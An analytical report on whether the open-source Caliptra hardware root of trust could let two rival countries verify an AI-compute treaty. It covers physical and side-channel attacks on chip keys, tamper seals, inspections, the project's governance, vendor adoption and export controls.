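CHIPS Alliance assumes a physical attacker with unrestricted access to the chip's pins and connectors, and considers two main kinds of attack. In fault injection, the attacker briefly disturbs the chip, for example with a voltage spike, so that it makes a mistake at a critical moment such as a signature check. In side-channel analysis, the attacker works out secrets by measuring the power the chip draws or the radiation it gives off. The threat model covers pouring liquid nitrogen over the package, but it excludes any attack that requires opening the package, although a state laboratory can open one.

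The specification is also unclear about how much protection a vendor has to provide. One part requires countermeasures against both kinds of attack, while the threat model lists them only "as strong recommendation". Their physical design is out of scope, so two accelerators with identical Caliptra RTL could differ greatly in how well they resist an attack. B's vendor could build weaker protection into the accelerators that B keeps for itself.

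Despite the exclusion, CHIPS Alliance does address one invasive attack, reading the fuses. Vendors have to shield the fuses that hold the UDS so that cutting into the chip to read them ruins it. The owner's field entropy also goes into fuses for the same protection. A thief who has ruined a chip can use its identity only by slipping a counterfeit into the supply chain, and CHIPS Alliance considers that much harder than copying a key from a chip that still works.

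This reasoning assumes that the chip's owner is the victim and would notice a missing part. In the running example, the owner, A, is the suspect and can write off a ruined accelerator as faulty. Even so, ruining the chip limits what A gains. If A destroys accelerator 17 to get its secrets, then has an ordinary computer answer B's requests as accelerator 17, A has one fewer accelerator and B can still check the other 9,999. The stolen identity would be useful mainly if A had an undeclared accelerator to put in the empty slot.

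If A stole the secrets and accelerator 17 still worked, the accelerator could run an altered F while the computer reported the genuine one, which would be much worse for B. The shielding therefore has to make any intrusion disable the whole accelerator, not just Caliptra.

A might not need to attack Caliptra, because F runs on a different processor, with whatever physical protection the vendor gave it. If A used a fault to get altered firmware past a signature check, the report would often still reveal it. But disturbing F's processor or its counters after startup would not change the measurements.

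### Power measurements on Adams Bridge

Much of the public evidence about Caliptra's physical security concerns Adams Bridge, the circuit that creates and checks its ML-DSA signatures. Karabulut and Azarderakhsh (2025), in *Efficient CPA Attack on Hardware Implementation of ML-DSA*, recovered some of the coefficients of a secret key, with a reported success rate of 99.99%. They used 10,000 power traces, each a recording of the power drawn during one signature. Similar attacks on earlier ML-DSA circuits had needed 66,000 to 70,000 traces. An attacker who recovered all the coefficients could forge signatures.

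The tests used an early version of the code (commit 8d38b94), which dates from late October 2024 according to *Why “Adams Bridge” Leaks* (Saarinen, 2025). They ran on a test board with an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reprogram, not on a production accelerator. This version had no protection against power analysis, and its documentation claimed none. The result shows how much an unprotected circuit leaks, but it does not measure the security of later versions.

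The designers have since added two protections, masking and shuffling. Masking splits a secret number into random parts. To hide the digit 7, a circuit might carry 4 and 3 one time and 9 and 8 the next, since 9 and 8 add up to 17 and the circuit ignores the tens digit. Either part alone reveals nothing about the 7. Shuffling randomizes the order of the steps.

In *Adam's Bridge Side-Channel Protection*, Microsoft engineers Bisheh-Niasar and Emre Karabulut describe how each step is protected. (Merve Karabulut, who worked on the attack, is a different person.) Adam's Bridge masks the multiplication that the attack had targeted and the first stage of the calculation that follows it. The later stages rely on shuffling alone.

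To look for leaks, they recorded the circuit's power use with a fixed input and with random inputs, then compared the two sets statistically. A score beyond ±4.5 suggests a leak. After a million traces on an FPGA, the scores stayed within that limit. *Adams Bridge Accelerator* (Bisheh-Niasar, Karabulut and colleagues, 2026), a fuller design paper, also reports no first-order leakage in critical parts of the circuit with up to a million traces. A first-order test looks at one point in the recording at a time. An attacker who combined measurements of both parts of a masked secret might still learn something, although this normally takes many more traces.

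The protection makes the circuit about six times as large and signing 37% slower. *Drop-In Masked Modular Reduction for ML-DSA* (Karabulut and Azarderakhsh, 2026) gives the same estimate for the area. It proposes a replacement for one masked step that uses 87% fewer FPGA logic blocks and shows no first-order leakage after more than a million traces. Saarinen puts the whole protected circuit at 0.114 square millimetres in a 5-nanometre process. This is a tiny part of a large accelerator, so area is a weak reason for leaving parts of the circuit unmasked.

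### Disagreement about the masking

Saarinen, a cryptographer at Tampere University in Finland, argues that Adams Bridge "is not really masked". He simulated the May 2025 release (versions 1.0 and 1.0.1), which already had partial masking, and found leaks with 11,000 traces. The largest leak scored about 185, against the limit of 4.5, and occurred where the circuit unpacks the secret key without masking it.

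He also objects that key generation has no masking. The designers answer that the usual attack compares many operations on the same secret, while key generation normally produces a new secret each time. This answer is weaker for Caliptra, because it regenerates the same identity keys at every cold start.

But Saarinen cautions that a leak does not mean an attacker can recover the key efficiently. A simulation lacks the electrical noise of a real chip, and Adams Bridge processes so many bits at once that an attacker learns little about each one.

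A later audit, Iskander and Kirah's *Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Hardware* (2026), reached a similar position. It found that the shuffling allows only 64 possible orders per layer of the calculation, far fewer than a full shuffle would. In simulation, the part of the circuit that includes the masked stage failed the leakage test, scoring 5.98 with 1,000 traces and 13.18 with 10,000. Iskander and Kirah had reported a pass in earlier versions of the paper, which they corrected after fixing the test inputs. They did not recover a key, and because their measurements also cover an unmasked stage, the leak may not come from the masking.

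Automated proofs have not settled whether the masking in Adams Bridge is secure. *Structural Dependency Analysis for Masked NTT Hardware* (2026) describes a tool that checks whether masked circuits keep the parts of each secret separate. The paper covers all 30 masked modules of Adams Bridge, but the tool timed out after five hours on the two largest ML-DSA modules, which are among the most important for security.

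More complete masking seems feasible. *A side channel hardened hardware accelerated implementation of ML-DSA in OpenTitan* describes ML-DSA software with first-order protection throughout, intended for future OpenTitan hardware. The paper is from lowRISC, the company that hosts the OpenTitan project.

Researchers have so far reported recovering key coefficients only from the unprotected version. *The 1-Bit Barrier is Universal* (2026) notes that both Karabulut and Azarderakhsh's attack and Saarinen's analysis predate Adams Bridge 2.0, which is part of Caliptra 2.1. The lack of a published attack on the newer version is encouraging for a cloud company but weaker evidence for B, because a state that had found one would keep it secret.

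Recording a million traces would also take much longer for some keys than for others. The LDevID key, on which B's register depends, signs only during a cold start. At one restart a minute, A would need about a week to record 10,000 signatures and almost two years to record a million. The FMC's key can sign whenever someone asks for a report, and at the designers' average speed a million signatures would take about six minutes. The test therefore gives B more confidence in the LDevID key than in the FMC's.

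If B requires both an ML-DSA and an ECDSA signature, breaking Adams Bridge would also give A only one of the two keys it needs, because a separate circuit produces the ECDSA signatures. However, both keys are derived from the UDS and the field entropy, so A could get both by stealing those secrets.

Certification could give the two countries a better idea of how long an attack takes. Common Criteria, an international scheme, scores attacks by factors such as time, expertise and equipment. But CHIPS Alliance does not require certification of Caliptra by itself, and commercial tests are short. According to Saarinen, one common profile for roots of trust allots 35 person-days to searching for vulnerabilities. Petrie and Aarne think a state might assign hundreds of specialists to cheating on a treaty.

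### What a stolen key is worth

In 2025, researchers with physical access to commercial confidential-computing systems obtained attestation keys from them. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* says they used this access to forge a report that passed verification at Intel's highest trust level, even though its measurements were nonsensical.

AMD and Intel said such attacks fall outside their products' threat models. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change the company's position. But AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announced fixes for a different attack that also required physical access and fell outside the threat model. A treaty could not depend on voluntary fixes, so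 the vendor would have to commit to repairs in advance.

These results do not carry over directly to Caliptra, which keeps its keys inside the chip. But they show that anyone who holds a single key can impersonate the chip in software, as with a copied UDS.

The damage depends partly on what the verifier accepts. Some networks let anyone join with any genuine processor, so a thief could use one key to create any number of imaginary machines. B has a register of 10,000 identities and expects one accelerator behind each, so one stolen identity hides only one accelerator. It also depends on which secret A has stolen:

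| Stolen secret | Chips that share it | What A could do | How B could recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| The FMC's key | One, with a particular FMC and security settings | Forge reports for that chip while it is supposed to run that FMC | Require a new FMC |
| The LDevID key, or the UDS and field entropy together | One | Forge any report from that chip | Burn new field entropy and register the chip again |
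| The key that decrypts the fuses, if the vendor uses one for a whole product | All chips of that product | Nothing by itself, but with a copy of a chip's fuses, calculate that chip's secrets | Replace the chips |

CHIPS Alliance advises vendors to treat any secret shared across a whole product as having little value, and none after a few quarters. A thief can destroy one chip to get the secret, and nobody will be alarmed by the loss. A treaty should therefore require each chip to have its own decryption key.

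If no two chips share a secret, A has to repeat the theft for each accelerator it wants to hide. If each theft took a team three weeks, 20 teams would need 150 weeks to steal the secrets from 1,000 accelerators. Those accelerators would then need about four months to reach the example limit of 10^25 operations, and by then they might be nearly obsolete. If each theft took a day, the same teams would finish in 50 days. The time per chip therefore matters more to B than whether an attack is possible, and no public measurement of that time exists for a production accelerator with Caliptra.

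### Seals and enclosures

Petrie and Aarne propose putting accelerators in secure enclosures. They think that, for checking a treaty, an enclosure only has to show whether someone has opened it. It does not have to stop the intruder, so it probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism. They also suggest borrowing seals and round-the-clock cameras from nuclear monitoring. Some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated, but defeating the seals on a large share of a datacenter's accelerators would be hard to hide.

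Seals would be especially useful against power analysis. The attack leaves no mark on the chip, but A would normally have to remove the accelerator from its server to get good measurements. A broken seal or a gap in the camera footage would then be B's only physical evidence.

B should apply the seals during the joint registration, immediately after the two countries burn the field entropy. If A had the accelerators to itself for even a few weeks between registration and sealing, it could steal the UDS and the new field entropy, and the seals would then protect accelerators whose keys A already had.

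The size of the enclosure is a compromise. If A's accelerators came in racks of 72, like NVIDIA's NVL72, B would need to seal only 139 racks instead of 10,000 separate accelerators. But an intruder who got into one rack would have access to all 72, and technicians would have to open racks more often for repairs. Petrie and Aarne cite a 54-day training run by Meta on 16,000 GPUs that was interrupted 466 times. Hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. At that rate, A's datacenter might have up to four hardware faults a day. Not every fault would require opening a rack, but it would be impractical for B to send an inspector for each one that did. A could install spare accelerators and leave broken ones in place until a scheduled visit.

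The enclosure is also difficult to cool. A modern accelerator gives off as much as 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through without leaving an opening for a probe.

A stronger enclosure would react to an intruder by erasing the accelerator's keys or destroying it. A might reject a device from B's vendor that could destroy A's accelerators, especially if a false alarm could set it off. Petrie and Aarne describe a less destructive alternative, in which the enclosure's walls contain a conductive mesh and a circuit calculates a secret key from the mesh's electrical properties. Opening the enclosure changes the mesh and so destroys the key. Caliptra has no such feature, but the agreement could require every report to carry a second signature, made with the enclosure's key. A would then have to defeat the enclosure as well as Caliptra.

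No enclosure would guarantee protection. Petrie and Aarne count only four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140. Nobody has publicly broken any of them, but Petrie and Aarne expect that states could probably defeat even the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

### Inspections and new secrets

Inspectors could compare an accelerator's reports over the network with one they collect on site. They would choose an accelerator at random, connect to it by cable and request a report. If A had destroyed the chip to steal its identity, no genuine accelerator would respond. The inspectors would also have to trace the cable to the chip, because A might have hidden a small computer holding the stolen key behind the connector.

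A copied key is harder to catch, since the real accelerator can still answer. But if the accelerator had been running an altered F while a computer sent the official reports, A would have to restart it with the genuine F before the inspectors connected. If F records a new random number at each start, the number in the accelerator's report would not match the one in the computer's reports. A could claim an innocent restart, but it would struggle to explain repeated restarts just before inspections. Inspectors would therefore need to reach the chosen accelerator within minutes.

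Inspectors may not need many visits. If they check 50 random accelerators a month, they would reach the running example's sample of 300 in six months. That sample has a 95% chance of including at least one of the 100 cheating accelerators, but inspectors would still have to recognise it as cheating when they test it.

B could also ask for random accelerators to receive new field entropy and be registered again, which would make any secrets stolen from them useless. But the first registration leaves each chip only one free slot. If the countries renewed 500 different accelerators every quarter, a stolen identity would still have an 80% chance of surviving the first year, and A could attack a renewed accelerator again, knowing that it had no slots left. The countries would probably do better to save the second slot for accelerators that come back from repair or are found with a broken seal.

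A new version of the FMC would renew the lower keys on all 10,000 accelerators at once, without using up any fuses. The two countries could approve a new version every few months, even if only the version number changed. Each update would shut out a thief who had stolen only the FMC's key, which is the easier target for power analysis because it signs on request. Updates would not stop someone with the LDevID key, who could certify a false key for any FMC.

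How often B should inspect depends on how quickly A can steal a key. Before signing the agreement, the two countries could give a joint laboratory some accelerators from the same order and have it try to extract the chips' secrets. Each side would be tempted to keep its best methods to itself, so B should assume that A can steal a key faster than the laboratory did.

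## Who runs the project and which chips contain it

The seventh condition for a neutral base is that both countries have chips with Caliptra and a say in its design. In late 2026 Caliptra is far from meeting this condition. Anyone may copy the design, but four American companies decide what goes into it, and no company seems to have publicly announced an AI accelerator that contains it.

### Four companies and a three-quarters vote

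According to CHIPS Alliance, Caliptra's technical committee consists of the founding companies, AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. It settles major technical issues by a three-quarters vote and also decides how the project is governed. If each company has one vote, any three can pass a change and any two can block one. All four founders have their headquarters in the United States, though the project's charter may let other members of the alliance nominate representatives.

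Outsiders can still take part. The working group meets every Thursday, and anyone who signs a contributor licence agreement can submit code. According to Whitehead and Trippel's *Caliptra Contributing Process*, contributors can submit small changes directly, but the committee must approve a written proposal for a large change before any of its code goes in. New hardware, changes to the boot process or the commands, and anything that alters the block's security count as large. Engineers from the consortium then review the code, run it through commercial design tools and sign off the security-critical parts.

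Most of what a treaty might add to the hardware or ROM would be a large change. Suppose A wanted more than two slots for field entropy, so that accelerators could go back for repair more often. Its engineers could write the proposal and the code, and argue for both at the Thursday meetings, but four companies would still make the decision. Those companies have no duties under the treaty and have good commercial reasons to keep the block small.

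Cryptography is likely to cause more friction. In its threat model, CHIPS Alliance assumes that any algorithm NIST has not approved provides no security. That rule is sensible for companies that sell to American customers, but China has its own algorithms, including SM2 for signatures and SM3 for hashing, and might not want its datacenters to depend entirely on American standards. Adding SM2 to the ROM's signature check would need the committee's approval.

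The founders' engineers are also likely to hear about flaws early, because they help maintain the code and review fixes. If B's government could compel them to share what they knew, it might learn of a permanent flaw in A's accelerators weeks before A did. Under the treaty, the two countries could ask the project to notify them both at the same time, although the maintainers might reasonably hesitate to report unpatched flaws to any government.

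### Copying the design, shaping it and signing for it

Caliptra's Apache 2.0 licence is irrevocable, so A could keep copying and using every release it had already downloaded, even if the project turned hostile to A. The specification has a separate licence, with a warning that companies outside the agreement may hold rights in what the specification describes, so a copier might still face a patent claim.

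The committee's vote does not install firmware on anyone's accelerator. If A's key is in the fuses, A can refuse to sign a harmful change to the runtime, whoever approved it. The owner's key therefore gives A more control over accelerators it has already bought than a seat on the committee would. The seat would matter for the next generation of chips, because no owner's signature covers the ROM or the circuits.

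### From promises to products

Soon after Caliptra's launch in October 2022, the semiconductor newsletter SemiAnalysis reported in *Caliptra – First Open-Source Silicon Going Into All Datacenter Chips* that Google and Microsoft aimed to have it in their own chips in 2024, with AMD soon after. SemiAnalysis also expected Google and Microsoft to require it in every compute, networking and storage chip they bought.

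Shah (2024) reported in *Chip Giants Finalize Specs Baking Security Into Silicon* that, as of April 2024, the first chips with Caliptra were due in 2026. Google told Shah that it was building Caliptra into its own designs and working with suppliers to add it to theirs, including GPUs.

CHIPS Alliance describes Caliptra as a "committed intercept" for Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and for AMD's server chips, meaning the companies have promised to include it in a future generation. It names no products and does not list NVIDIA. Microsoft's *Caliptra 2.1* (2025) claims "broad adoption" since version 1.0 but also names no products. ABI Research, a technology consultancy, wrote in late 2025 that none of the vendors it discussed, including AMD, NVIDIA and Marvell, had announced a product line with Caliptra.

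Smaller suppliers have been more specific:

- ScaleFlux announced the FC5116, which StorageNewsletter (2024) reported as the first controller for solid-state drives to include Caliptra. The announcement came before version 2.0, so the block is presumably a 1.x version.
- ASPEED's AST2700 is a management controller, a small computer that monitors and restarts a server. ServeTheHome saw one on a circuit board and reported that it adds root-of-trust features with Caliptra. The *AST2700 Enablement Guide*, written for firmware developers, covers its measured boot and DICE certificates.
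- Axiado offers Caliptra 1.0 as an option in a security chip for servers. The company has also demonstrated its version working with servers based on AMD's EPYC processors.

B could not learn from any of these what an accelerator had booted. Caliptra in a management controller attests to that controller, and in Axiado's demonstration Caliptra was in Axiado's chip, not in AMD's processors. A datacenter operator could truthfully advertise servers with Caliptra even if none of their accelerators had it.

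Other security hardware is easy to confuse with Caliptra. *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture* (Kelly, 2025) reports that Microsoft put its Integrated HSM (hardware security module), a chip that guards customers' keys, in all new Azure servers in 2025, but it lists Caliptra as a separate technology. Design & Reuse reported that Marvell, Microsoft and Oracle set up a group in October 2026 to standardise such modules. Their announcement does not mention Caliptra.

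The large vendors' advertising does not show whether their chips contain Caliptra. AMD promotes a hardware root of trust in its EPYC 9006 server processors, and ITdaily's *AMD Epyc Venice* reports post-quantum cryptography in the root of trust of AMD's new Venice generation. That root of trust could be Caliptra 2.x or a proprietary design. Converge Digest describes secure boot and SPDM attestation in NVIDIA's BlueField-4 network processor, which could also come from either. ABI Research notes that NVIDIA has a proprietary root of trust for each family of its GPUs and network processors.

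| Part of an AI server | Named chips with Caliptra | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI accelerator | None found | Unknown for Google's and Microsoft's own designs; NVIDIA has a proprietary root of trust |
| Main processor | None found | AMD has committed to Caliptra for server chips, and Google and Microsoft for their own cloud chips |
| Network processor | None found | NVIDIA has a proprietary root of trust |
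| Drive controller | ScaleFlux FC5116 | Announced; unclear whether it is shipping |
| Management or security chip | ASPEED AST2700, Axiado's security chip | Both demonstrated; unclear how many are in use |

Google and Microsoft may already have accelerators with Caliptra, since they design chips for their own datacenters and have little need to advertise every component. More drives may follow, because Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm helped to develop the drive-encryption scheme in version 2.1. A and B could not base an agreement on guesses, so they would need each vendor to state, for each product, which version of Caliptra it contains and whether it uses passive or subsystem mode.

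### A closed block around the open one

In September 2026 the chip-design company Rambus announced a commercial security block that supports the Caliptra specification. According to Design & Reuse's *Rambus Enhances Enterprise-Grade Security for Data Center and AI SoCs with CryptoManager*, the block works beside an unmodified Caliptra core and handles traffic between the core and the rest of the chip. It adds protection against power analysis and fault injection, and it supports regional cryptographic algorithms. A country might therefore get its national cryptography without asking the committee, though not in Caliptra's own ROM.

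This gives chip companies a convenient way to fill the gaps that the open design leaves, but it may create a new problem for B. A block in that position could submit false measurements even if the Caliptra core were authentic, as the vendor's boot code could in passive mode. B would need to review the Rambus block too, or at least the part that carries measurements.

"Supports the Caliptra specification" is also a weaker claim than "contains Caliptra", because a company could build a closed block that accepts the same commands and returns reports in the same format. Caliptra's years of public review would then give B no information about the circuits that produced the report.

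### Chinese chips and export rules

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, although the terms have changed several times. China would therefore rely at least partly on domestic accelerators, such as Huawei's Ascend chips. There appears to be no public statement that Huawei or any other Chinese accelerator maker uses Caliptra. Huawei presumably has its own root of trust, and China has national standards for trusted computing, including one for a security chip similar to the one in most PCs but with Chinese cryptographic algorithms.

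ABI Research lists two companies with Chinese ties among the core members of the wider CHIPS Alliance: Futurewei, Huawei's American research company, and VeriSilicon, a chip-design firm in Shanghai. Membership doesn't give either company a vote on Caliptra's committee, and it isn't evidence that they use the code.

US export rules restrict copying Caliptra less than they restrict buying accelerators. They generally exempt freely available technology and software, and the exemption largely covers published encryption code that uses standard algorithms. A Chinese company can therefore probably download the RTL and build it into a chip without an American licence. The exemption would not cover private engineering help, an unpublished layout or the finished accelerator, so an American vendor might still need a licence to help A integrate the block.

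The rules could also change. Caliptra's processors use RISC-V, an open instruction set. In 2020 the organisation behind it moved its legal home from the United States to Switzerland because members feared trade restrictions. Some members of Congress later called for limits on American work on RISC-V that might help China. Caliptra's host, CHIPS Alliance, has not moved. The Linux Foundation's *Directed Fund Participation Agreement* describes it as part of a Delaware company, so it remains subject to American law. Tighter rules could cut A off from future releases and from discussions with the developers, but not from the copies it already had.

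### Accelerators already installed

A firmware update cannot add Caliptra to an existing accelerator, and new accelerators that include it would take time to produce. The project's developers expected about two years between the 1.0 specification and the first chips.

Suppose countries A and B agreed on a version of Caliptra in January 2027, and accelerators containing it went on sale in January 2029. By Petrie and Aarne's estimate of how long older accelerators stay useful, chips without Caliptra would still matter until sometime between late 2031 and the end of 2032. Until then, the countries would need seals, network taps and inspections for the older chips, and they might come to prefer keeping those methods.

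### OpenTitan as an alternative

OpenTitan reached the market before Caliptra. Design & Reuse's *OpenTitan® Partnership Makes History as First Open-Source Silicon Project to Reach Commercial* reported in 2024 that OpenTitan was commercially available as a separate chip from the Taiwanese company Nuvoton. In November 2023, the project had announced a version that can be built into larger chips, so OpenTitan is also an alternative to Caliptra for accelerators.

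OpenTitan's legal home may also suit A better, because its host, lowRISC, is British. But A would not necessarily have more influence over the project. OpenTitan's *Technical Charter* gives each voting member of the steering committee one vote, but also lets the project director approve or reject proposals alone when necessary. The technical committee appoints the people who give final approval to code. A state might worry more about one director who can decide alone than about four companies that have to agree.

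The two projects also share people. According to CHIPS Alliance, lowRISC has worked with Google and Microsoft on testing Caliptra 2.2. Caliptra's main advantage is that its founders make or buy most of the world's AI accelerators and could choose to include it in them.

### Adopt, fork or build separately

The quickest option would be for the treaty to require a specific published release of Caliptra, unmodified. The founders' self-interest would give A some protection. If Google and Microsoft run the same circuits in their own datacenters, a back door in the public RTL would endanger B's most valuable companies as well as A. Commercial users would also pay for most of the testing and repairs.

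Many of the weaknesses that matter to a treaty can be fixed by using options the design already allows. The two countries could agree on a profile, a list of settings that requires a filled owner-key fuse, a vendor signature on the manifest, a working command for field entropy, and no vendor override. The committee would not have to vote on this. Some missing features may also be added for commercial reasons. CHIPS Alliance advertised an October 2026 conference talk by two Microsoft engineers, Karabulut and Mhatre, on refreshing a chip's identity without large numbers of fuses. This method might ease the two-slot limit on field entropy.

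However, A would depend on its rival's companies again with every new generation of accelerators. The treaty could freeze the version, but then new accelerators would have the old flaws in the ROM.

A joint fork would give A and B equal control over a separate copy of the code. They could add entropy slots, put SM2 beside ECDSA in the ROM, and have the hardware record a random number at each start to reveal hidden restarts. The Apache licence allows this without the founders' consent, but the fork would need their consent to use the Caliptra name.

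Someone would have to maintain a fork of Caliptra. In the months after the March 2026 firmware release, Caliptra's developers fixed more than one security bug a week on average. Each time a fix became public, the fork would remain vulnerable until both governments approved the fix. Vendors might also refuse to build a second version of an expensive accelerator for a treaty market. The fork's engineers would answer to two governments that each had a motive to weaken the fork.

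Each country could instead build its own root of trust to a shared specification. This would be the easiest option to accept politically, since neither would have to buy from the other or run the other's circuits. Separate designs would also be less likely to share a flaw. The approach is technically feasible. Kelly puts the whole Caliptra subsystem at 1,640,145 logic gates, plus 585 kilobytes of memory, and even a factory ten or fifteen years behind the leaders could probably fit that into a few square millimetres.

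For verification, though, separate designs are the worst of these options. The country under inspection would design the chip, manufacture it, certify its identity and keep it in its own buildings. A already faces this situation, its hardest case, when it inspects B's accelerators, and separate designs would put B in the same position when it inspects A's. A shared format would make the two countries' reports look alike but not make them equally trustworthy, and reviewers would have to examine two sets of source code and silicon.

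In a better version of this idea, both countries' chipmakers would build the same published RTL into their own accelerators. Reviewers would then have one design to study, and A would not need B's permission to use it. Each country would still have to examine samples of the other's chips. This seems the most promising option if A's chipmakers are willing, and it requires neither a fork nor a change in who runs the project.

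A could still ask for a seat on the committee, but one seat would not give it a veto. If the committee had five members with one vote each, a three-quarters majority would take four votes, and the founders could supply all of them. With two seats out of six, A could block a change, because the majority would then take five votes and the founders would have only four. The founders would have little commercial reason to offer A two seats, so B's government would probably have to persuade them.
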